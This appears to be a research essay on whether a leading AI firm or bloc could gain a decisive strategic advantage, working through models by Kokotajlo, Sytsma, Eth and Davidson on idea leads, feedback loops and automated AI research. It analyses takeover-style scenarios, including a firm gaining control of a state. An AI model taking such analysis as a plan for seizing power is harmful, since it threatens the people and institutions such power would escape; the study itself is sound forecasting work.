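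Customers also give a company an advantage that rivals can't download. A company whose model does real work for millions of people can see where the model fails and what users wanted instead, and can improve the model and the software around it. This may be partly why Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their combined benchmark. Rivals can buy specialised training data, as Chinese companies do, but companies don't usually sell what they learn from their customers.

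### Models that nobody outside has seen

All the measured gaps start from a model's release, and companies often finish a model months earlier. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, counting from mid-February 2026 to the release of Fable 5. To find the real lead, one has to correct for the delays on both sides:

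real lead = measured lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the measured lead is six months, but the leader waits 114 days to release its model and the follower waits one month, the real lead is almost nine months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the real lead is shorter than the measured one, though Chinese companies seem to spend less time on safety testing. Epoch also warns that the leading companies withhold some of their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, so its index can't include them.

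Delaying a model's release also slows some kinds of copying. Rivals need access to a model to distil it, and they may not realise what is possible until they see it. But a delay doesn't stop staff from leaving or rivals from making the same discovery independently. If a company held every model back for a year while its competitors released theirs promptly, it could therefore be well over a year ahead even though every public measurement showed a lead of a few months.

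## Can a lead grow even though ideas spread?

A leading company can keep losing secrets and still pull further ahead, as long as it finds new ones faster than the old ones leak. Its idea lead then grows, but its time lead may still shrink because its followers are speeding up too. A writer who argued in 2019 for a single winner overlooked this difference and later withdrew the argument. In a 2026 model from RAND, an American research organisation, a lead between two countries can keep widening while technology spreads, if other kinds of feedback are strong enough.

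### Sharing and hoarding

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected the arrival of advanced AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no project would get far ahead of the others. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the forecast but still put the chance that one project would gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

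Kokotajlo begins with a historical argument that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years before. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks Germany in 1939 would have been a clear favourite against the entire world of 1910. A country with a 30-year lead over its contemporaries could therefore have taken over the world, though none ever had one. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is a hundred times as fast, a lead of less than four months should be. Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian, and beating an older army is easier than ruling the people it defended. But leads of this length do occur, and the gaps of four to nine months between American and Chinese models in 2026 are within his range.

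The second half is a simple model of how a project might keep such a lead. Each project finds ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each one. It can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose there are 10,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 300 more, and each of 20 rivals has hoarded 100. The leader can use 10,300 ideas and each rival 10,100. Together the rivals have hoarded 2,000 ideas, far more than the leader, but none of them can use the others' hoards. If having more ideas helps a project find more, the leader's hoard grows faster than any rival's. The leader can therefore extend its lead over each rival without out-researching all of them together, which Hanson argues it would have to do.

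The leader might lose its secret discoveries through leaks, or because it has to sell products that others can copy. Kokotajlo did not expect either pressure to grow 10 to 100 times stronger, even if research became that much faster. He expected investors to keep funding unprofitable projects for years, as Google's parent company was then doing by spending around a billion dollars a year on DeepMind. He also thought a company could keep secrets better than a country. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

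Kokotajlo was right about the investors, as OpenAI's losses in 2025 show. But he also imagined the leading companies keeping their innovations to themselves, and so far they have instead competed to sell their newest models.

### Could a firm do what a major power might?

Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerates. He did not think a firm could do the same, mainly because firms depend on trade. A firm sells others the use of its inventions and spends the money on further research and on other firms' technology. A firm that hoards everything loses that income. If the 20 rivals in the example license their private ideas to one another, each can use 12,000 ideas, and the leader, with 10,300, is well behind.

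Christiano also thought that AI progress depends more on computing power, energy and data than on a few people's insights. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

Kokotajlo replied that a firm which refuses to sell will fall behind in the long run, but that a few years of investors' money might be enough. He doubted that rivals could pool their research and keep it from the leader, since a large coalition includes many people who might leak it. He later added that a firm would not have to fight a state if it could gain control of one, for example by lobbying with the help of advanced technology. These replies are fairly convincing if the decisive period lasts two or three years. Over ten years, the lost income and the need for other people's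 chips would matter much more.

### Three years or four months

Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in early 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had found that he was treating a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time, a mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed.

Suppose the leader has 300 more ideas than the follower. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present total. If progress speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 1,000 a year, it needs only 0.3 years, or a little under four months. The leader has lost no ideas, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths. To be three years ahead at the new pace, the leader needs a gap of 3,000 ideas, so it has to find 2,700 more that the follower doesn't get. The original argument depends on the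 assumption that a three-year lead at the start would still be a three-year lead once everyone was moving ten times as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to real models. In early 2026, the gap between open and closed models was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Gaining 8 points takes about seven months at the recent pace of progress, and would take about three weeks at ten times that pace.

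A leader can keep its time lead if every project hoards all its ideas. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year and the follower is a year behind. The leader has 200 ideas when the follower has 100, then 400 to 200, then 800 to 400. The idea lead doubles each year, while the time lead stays at one year. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

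The lead grows slowly if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which Kokotajlo likens to a strong wind pushing both cars. Say the follower gains 1,000 public ideas a year and, to favour the leader, finds none of its own. The leader gains the same 1,000 plus about 111 that it hoards. At that rate, it needs more than 24 years to add the missing 2,700.

If progress keeps accelerating, so that everyone's stock of ideas doubles at regular intervals, the time lead settles at:

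time lead = doubling time × log₂(leader's ideas ÷ follower's ideas)

The logarithm is the number of times the follower's stock must double to match the leader's. The table assumes that the leader keeps all its discoveries secret, everyone else publishes, and nothing leaks.

| Leader's own share of its new ideas | Leader's ideas ÷ follower's | Time lead if ideas double every 15 years | Time lead if ideas double every year |
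|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 2.3 years | 1.8 months |
| 30% | 1.43 | 7.7 years | 6.2 months |
| 50% | 2 | 15 years | 12 months |
| 75% | 4 | 30 years | 24 months |

### Would 30 percent be enough?

Kokotajlo still thinks one corporation could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it was making about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. For comparison, a leading firm could plausibly have between a tenth and a third of the computing power used for AI experiments. Kokotajlo doesn't show how he got 30 percent, but we can roughly check it with the formula.

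He thought a country in the industrial era would have needed a lead of about 30 years. If useful ideas doubled every 15 years, as the world economy did more recently, 30 years is two doublings, and the leader must find 75 percent of its new ideas itself. If ideas doubled only every 50 years, 30 years is 0.6 of a doubling, and the leader needs to find only 34 percent itself. His figure is therefore possible, but only on assumptions that favour the leader.

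The size of the lead depends as much on whether rivals publish their ideas as on the leader's share of all ideas. Suppose ten firms produce the other 70 percent equally and, like the leader, keep all their ideas secret. Each then has 7 ideas for every 30 the leader has, so the leader has 4.3 times as many, a lead of just over two doublings. If the rivals publish, the leader's 30 percent share puts it only half a doubling ahead. Secrecy among the followers can therefore help the leader more than its own secrecy does, though licensing, leaks and simultaneous invention reduce the effect.

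### Which kind of lead brings power?

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether power might depend on a lead measured in ideas rather than years. He answered "Maybe", and said that data on past leads might settle the question. If the number of years ahead a country needed to be to dominate has fallen as fast as the number of ideas per year has risen, power depends on the lead in ideas.

His historical argument implies this. Three years are enough at tenfold speed only because they bring as many new ideas as 30 years did before, which is 3,000 at the old rate of 100 a year. A leader with 300 exclusive ideas is just as powerful after everyone speeds up, but by this standard it never had more than a tenth of the ideas it needed.

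The answer probably depends on what the leader wants to do. If two armies fight tomorrow, a follower four months behind can't use ideas it doesn't have yet. If the leader first needs two years to build factories, a four-month lead is of little use, because rivals will have the same ideas long before the factories open. The kind of advantage matters too. Another reader of the retraction distinguished a broad advantage across many abilities from an overwhelming advantage in one important ability, which might take far fewer ideas.

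However, ideas may not leak faster when research speeds up. Suppose the leader finds 11 ideas of its own a year and each stays secret for a year. It then has 11 exclusive ideas at any time, and a follower gaining 100 ideas a year needs 40 days to gain that many. If research becomes ten times as fast but secrets still last a year, the leader has 110 exclusive ideas, and a follower gaining 1,000 a year still needs 40 days. If leaks also become ten times as fast, the leader has only 11 exclusive ideas, which the follower can match in four days. So when leaks don't speed up, the leader stays the same number of days ahead but has more exclusive ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks make a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of acceleration, but he wasn't sure that they outweigh the effect he had overlooked.

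### Feedback between two blocs

Kokotajlo's model counts only ideas. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), presents a more detailed model that also includes how widely an economy uses AI and how much hardware it has for running AI. Sytsma compares a leading bloc with a follower and asks when a temporary head start turns into a permanent and growing advantage in income. His report cites Kokotajlo's original post as an argument that a decisive advantage could arise under gradual progress, but doesn't mention the retraction.

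The model follows three gaps between the blocs:

- **Technology.** This gap closes as the follower learns and copies. It widens if using AI more gives the leader data and experience that improve its models.
- **Deployment**, meaning how widely each economy uses AI. Better AI is worth using more, so a technology gap widens this one. It closes as the follower adopts AI too.
- **Hardware**, such as chips, data centres and electricity. The richer bloc can invest more, so this gap widens with the income gap and closes as the follower builds. If hardware is scarce, it limits deployment.

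Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms. A technology gap of 0.7 means the leader's AI is about twice as good, and an income gap of 4.6 means its income is a hundred times the follower's. Once the head start is over and while hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens (the letters here are simpler than Sytsma's):

yearly change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap

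yearly change in deployment gap = *c* × technology gap + *d* × deployment gap

The first number, *a*, is the diffusion rate. If it is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap after *t* years is e^(−0.14*t*) times its original size, so it halves every 0.693 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 5 years. If *a* is positive, a technology lead grows by itself, as it might if better AI helps the leader make even better AI.

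The gaps close in the long run only if both of these conditions hold:

*a* + *d* < 0 and *a* × *d* > *b* × *c*

The second condition compares the spread of technology and its use (*a* × *d*) with a loop in which wider use improves the AI and better AI leads to wider use (*b* × *c*). If the loop is stronger, a lead can keep growing even when *a* is negative and the technology is constantly spreading to the follower.

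Sytsma gives examples of both outcomes. In the one he calls a "scaling wall", *a* and *d* are both −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The gaps close because *a* + *d* is negative and *a* × *d*, at 0.0625, is much larger than *b* × *c*, at 0.005. If both gaps start at 0.1, the technology gap initially changes by −0.025 + 0.005 = −0.02 a year, and the deployment gap by 0.01 − 0.025 = −0.015.

In the "development flywheel", *a* and *d* are −0.2, so the technology spreads almost as fast, but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. That makes *a* × *d* 0.04 and *b* × *c* 0.81. If both gaps start at 0.1, each initially grows at 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07 a year, which is 70% of its size. Compounded continuously at that rate, both gaps double about every year.

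A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel but doesn't stop it. Deployment can then grow only as fast as hardware, so the loop goes through income. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more again. The gaps widen if:

*b* × *m* > *a* × (*k* + *m*)

Here *m* is how strongly extra income adds to the hardware gap, and *k* is the rate at which that gap changes by itself. In the flywheel example, *m* is 0.1 and *k* is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The gaps still widen, but they eventually double about every four and a half years instead of every year. In the scaling wall example, *m* is 0.01 and *k* is −0.25, so the left side is 0.0005 and the right side is 0.06. The gaps close because the left side is now smaller than the right.

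### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
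|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In this model, whether the lead grows or fades depends mainly on the strength of the feedback. A longer head start hardly affects this, but it makes the gap more likely to reach a hundredfold within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold, and the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

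Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive *a*, meaning that technology reinforced itself. Of the other 82, 80 reached the gap through the loop of income and hardware. Only two did so through the pure flywheel, because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware. Sytsma's shorter essay on the project, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

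### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws were positive. In this model, a positive *a* always makes the gaps widen, so the choice of range determined in advance the direction of about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. The results therefore don't establish a roughly even chance of extreme dominance.

About 78 percent of the runs with a positive *a* reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the rest. Someone who accepts the model's other assumptions and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that technology will reinforce itself in this way should put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent. That rises to about 70 percent if they think self-reinforcement is 90 percent likely. Sytsma says the results describe how competition might work under certain conditions and are not forecasts.

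The upper limit of 0.50 rests on a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by 1.4 logarithmic units a year and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's gain stays out of the follower's reach:

1.4 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525

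This assumes that only the leader has automated its AI research, which is one of the main points in dispute. The model also multiplies the result by the existing gap, even though the calculation gives a fixed amount that the leader gains each year. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the model makes the lead grow faster than the calculation supports.

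The ranges for *b* and *c* also make the lead more likely to widen. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that they have no empirical precedent. At the midpoint of both ranges, *b* × *c* is 0.25. At the fastest spreading he allows, *a* × *d* is 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11. When hardware is plentiful, average feedback therefore outweighs even the fastest spreading.

Sytsma's model also simplifies by keeping the rates the same however large the gap becomes. A follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that if catching up became faster as the gap grew, a lead that widens forever in his model could settle at a very large but finite size.

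### From blocs to firms

Christiano had already accepted that a major power might pull far ahead, and Sytsma models this case. His model has two countries, a leader and a follower, with no trade in goods or services. He also assumes that AI can do all human work, though he shows that the gaps can still widen if AI replaces people less completely.

A state can also respond in ways that a firm can't, such as by imposing export controls, although a firm can ask a government to impose them. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only about 12 percent of those with it.

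Firms probably also lose their leads faster than blocs do. Sytsma's fastest diffusion rate halves a technology gap in 2.3 years. That may be reasonable for a whole economy, but Mansfield found that rivals usually learned how a new product worked within about a year, and DeepSeek matched o1 in less than nine months. If a firm's leads in technology and deployment would each halve every year without feedback, *a* and *d* are both −0.69. If *b* and *c* are equal, each must then exceed 0.69 for the lead to grow, compared with 0.2 in a bloc where *a* and *d* are −0.2. But the feedback might be stronger inside a firm, because a company can learn from all its customers, while companies in a bloc seldom share what they learn from theirs.

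## What happens to a firm's share if it automates research first?

A firm that relies on human researchers can expand its research only as fast as it can hire. If AI does the research, the limit is how many copies of a model the firm's chips can run, so the firm could add a hundred thousand researchers without hiring anyone. Its share of the world's research effort could then rise much faster than its share of spending. This possibility is the most serious challenge to Hanson's argument, which assumes that whatever speeds up the leader speeds up everyone else by about as much.

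### From chips to researchers

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. An invented example shows what this might do to a firm's share. It assumes that:

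1. The firm employs 2,000 of the world's 300,000 AI researchers. (Eth and Davidson put the world total in the hundreds of thousands.)
2. It trained its best model on 15 trillion words in 100 days.
3. Learning from a word takes three times as much computing power as producing one, and the chips are equally efficient at both.
4. The firm uses a tenth of these chips to run AI researchers, and each copy produces ten words a second.
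5. The copies never stop, so they work 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.
6. An hour of a copy's work is worth an hour of a human researcher's.
7. Nobody else automates.

The calculation is then:

words the chips can produce in 100 days = 3 × 15 trillion = 45 trillion

copies at once = 45 trillion ÷ 8.64 million seconds ÷ 10 ≈ 520,000

AI researchers, in human terms = 520,000 × 0.1 × 4.2 ≈ 218,000

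firm's share = (2,000 + 218,000) ÷ (300,000 + 218,000) ≈ 42 percent

The firm had 0.7 percent of the world's AI researchers before, and it has not bought a single chip. The sixth and seventh assumptions matter most:

| What changes | AI researchers, in human terms | Firm's share of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 218,000 | 42% |
| A copy needs 10 hours to do an hour's human work | 22,000 | 7% |
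| A copy needs 1,000 hours | 218 | 0.7% |
| Ten equal firms automate at once | 218,000 each | 9% |
| A year passes and software becomes four times as efficient | 872,000 | 75% |

The 1,000-hour case is a real possibility. Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. They expect this ratio to fall quickly because the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, which is also why the last row uses a fourfold gain.

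These are shares of AI research only. If the world has ten million researchers in all fields, the firm's 220,000 make up about 2 percent of them.

AI labour isn't free either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, which would come to almost $900,000 over a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than that, but its AI agents are still a large expense for now.

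### When does research speed itself up?

So far the firm has made one big jump. Eth and Davidson also ask whether its AI researchers could keep improving their own software faster and faster on the same chips, which they call a *software intelligence explosion*.

They illustrate it with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. These shrinking intervals never add up to more than eight months, however many there are, so in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient by then. In practice, some physical limit would stop progress sooner.

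A follower falls much further behind in the explosive case than in the fizzling one. Suppose a rival automates six months after the leader and then progresses in the same way, so that it always trails by six months. In the explosive case, seven and a half months after the leader automated, the leader's software has doubled in efficiency nine times and is 512 times as efficient as at the start, while the rival hasn't completed one doubling. In the fizzling case, the leader is four times as efficient as the rival at the same point, and only twice as efficient by month 30.

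Eth and Davidson summarise the returns to software research in one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling then takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/*r* − 1)

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with this slowdown, the software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If *r* is 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

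If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, *r* is roughly 1 ÷ β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for computer chips, which gives an *r* of 5, the same as Davidson's separate estimate for AI chips. They estimate a β above 3 for the whole American economy, which gives an *r* of only about 0.3.

Estimating *r* for software means comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the total research on it has grown. Most of the figures below come from earlier work by Epoch AI.

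| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its *r* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because these figures miss entirely new abilities and some improvements made after the main training. Each adjustment could double *r*, but both are judgements based on little measurement. The image recognition figure also concerns how efficiently one can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently one can run it. Sytsma's RAND model builds on similarly uncertain estimates.

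### Experiments, training runs and stubborn tasks

All these estimates come from decades when computing power was growing. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to more researchers may have come from more chips. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their range for *r* to between 0.5 and 2 when the number of chips is fixed, and the threshold of 1 is well inside that range. They give a software intelligence explosion a 30 to 60 percent chance if AI can do all AI research, the hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

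The invented firm shows how much experiments could matter. It has 110 times as many researchers as before but only nine-tenths of its chips left for experiments, so each researcher has less than a hundredth of the former computing power. If research output depends equally on both, in proportion to the square root of each, it rises by a factor of:

√(110 × 0.9) ≈ 10

The firm then does as much research as 20,000 people used to do, and its share of AI research is 6 percent instead of 42 percent. If researchers can't substitute for experiments at all, extra researchers add almost nothing.

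Eth and Davidson list several ways around a shortage of computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They might also learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But many past algorithms may have been easy discoveries that became possible only when chips reached a new scale. With a fixed number of chips, such discoveries would run out.

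Training takes time too. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they fit into eight months. Training time would therefore delay an explosion without preventing it, provided that researchers can keep shortening the runs. They would have to use some of their efficiency gains to do so, which leaves less for making the models better.

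Some tasks may also resist automation. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. People would move to the tasks AI does badly, which would raise this limit. There is no agreed list of research tasks, but Epoch AI has made a first attempt, rating more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them. OpenAI also expects hard-to-automate tasks and computing power to constrain progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

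In other fields, the slow tasks are mostly physical. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test on patients. An AI that designed it overnight would shorten the total from ten years to eight. The AI could also choose better candidates. If one drug in five passed its trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. But the trials need hospitals, which an AI company does not own. A new kind of reactor or battery factory needs sites, equipment and years of operation before engineers know how well it works. A firm could therefore do nearly half the world's AI research and still have little effect on the pace of medicine, energy or manufacturing, unless it worked with the companies that have the equipment.

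### What AI researchers could do in 2026

The best evidence on how much research AI can already do comes from inside the companies. OpenAI measured how often coding agents finished the research tasks that its staff gave them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring a training run to 35 percent for launching one and 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users.

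OpenAI acknowledges that part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). By October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Yet the staff who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding tool. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

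Success on tasks doesn't show how much faster a company's models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

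That estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. If the employees were even roughly right, something other than their own speed was limiting progress. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year. Its result doesn't show that *r* is above 1 with fixed hardware, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

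AI has done less well on tests that require new ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for chips, and access to the open web, where the answer was not available. The original researchers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

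The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the research team had not expected, but their judgement was poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected promising ideas because of small, weak experiments and left more than half of their model-use budgets unspent. AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of starting again. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

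Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions like these. Much of it may come from trying many changes and keeping whatever raises a score, which agents do far better than they answer open-ended questions.

The AI company Prime Intellect gave newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a research task in which they could test each change and build on whatever worked. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up other people's solutions. They differed widely in which experiments they chose and how carefully they ran them, but none came up with a fundamentally new method, and the components of the winning solutions all resembled published ones.

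These results suggest that the hypothetical firm's 218,000 AI researchers would currently be more like capable engineers who need someone to tell them what to work on. If good research questions are scarce, the firm is still limited by how many its 2,000 people can come up with, and its share of new ideas rises far less than its share of labour.

### How soon, if at all?

Forecasts differ mainly over how long this limit will last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic investigation, thinks a naive extrapolation of the results leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra also concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI roughly doubles the earlier pace.

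According to the essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the effective workforce of each leading American company will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. But this might only speed up the familiar kind of progress, which could matter less than many people in the industry believe. OpenAI's staff disagree about how long people will stay ahead of AI agents. Infobae reports that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer, while others said that agents still lack taste in research and produce poor work that needs close checking.

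Recent evidence suggests that AI is speeding up progress more than expected, but that its ability to work alone is growing more slowly than expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and finds that the length of task its agents can complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. The two findings are compatible because AI can speed up a company considerably as an assistant without being able to work alone for long.

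### Would copying speed up too?

A firm that automates first gains little lasting advantage if rivals can copy its discoveries as quickly as it makes them. Kokotajlo doubts they could, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed, even if the leader's research goes a hundred times faster than before. Once AI does the research, hardly anyone will know the important secrets, so few people could take them to a new employer or sell them to a spy. Kokotajlo also thinks it would be much easier to keep copies of an AI from leaking secrets than a whole industry of people, and that better AI could help the leader defend itself against hackers.

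Davidson replies that AI would help imitators as well as inventors. An imitator already has clues, such as a product to examine or a public demonstration, so it is hard to see why AI would speed up inventing more than copying. He also suspects that spies and hackers account for only a small part of the knowledge that spreads. OpenAI, for example, taught its rivals a good deal about o1 by selling it and describing it in public.

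Much of this disagreement came from different assumptions about the rivals. Kokotajlo assumed that the leader would have superhuman AI while its rivals' engineers still worked at human speed. Davidson assumed that the rivals would have nearly as good AI. The table shows why this matters if the leader's research becomes ten times as fast. Its starting point is the 8.5 months that open models needed to match o1, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

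| How much faster copying becomes | Time to copy | What the leader does meanwhile, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 8.5 months | 7 years of progress |
| 3 times | 2.8 months | 2.4 years |
| 10 times | 26 days | 8.5 months |

A follower may not reach the last row even with the best AI. Epoch AI estimates that training a new model takes about three months, which would keep the follower near the middle row unless training also became much faster.

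Davidson grants that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much cleverer. A rival using its own, older AI might then be too slow to keep up by copying. But if the explosion then stalled, the rival would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and would have time to catch up if the leader still needed years to build factories.

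A rival might also rent the leader's AI and use it to copy the leader. The leader would have good reason to forbid this, but two or three leading companies competing for customers might find it hard to refuse business. These companies can already keep their best models to themselves for a while. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and Anthropic also removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently believes that rivals would learn from its methods and that it can still keep them secret. If a company uses each new model internally for four months before selling it, outsiders always do their research with AI that is at least four months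 older. That is a small handicap at the old pace of research, but at ten times that pace, four months brings as much progress as more than three years did before.

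## Could a research lead make one firm larger than the rest of the economy?

A firm that did nearly half of the world's AI research would still own very few of the world's factories, mines and power stations. To outgrow everyone else, it would have to use its lead in software to gain most of the world's physical capital (buildings, machines and infrastructure) before its rivals caught up. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of a software intelligence explosion, examines this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it tried very hard to keep its technology to itself. He thinks a single firm is unlikely to manage it, though he finds the idea surprisingly plausible.

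### Why a larger economy might pull away

If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both double every 30 years, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers. They would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, and growth would keep speeding up. In his simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

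output after *t* years = starting output ÷ (1 − starting growth rate × *t*)

Suppose one country produces 60 percent of world output and grows at 3 percent a year at first, while the other produces 40 percent and so starts at 2 percent. After 30 years, the larger economy is 10 times its original size and the smaller one 2.5 times, so the larger one produces 86 percent of the total. Three years later it produces 98 percent. Soon after that, the formula gives infinite output, so it can only apply until some physical limit slows growth.

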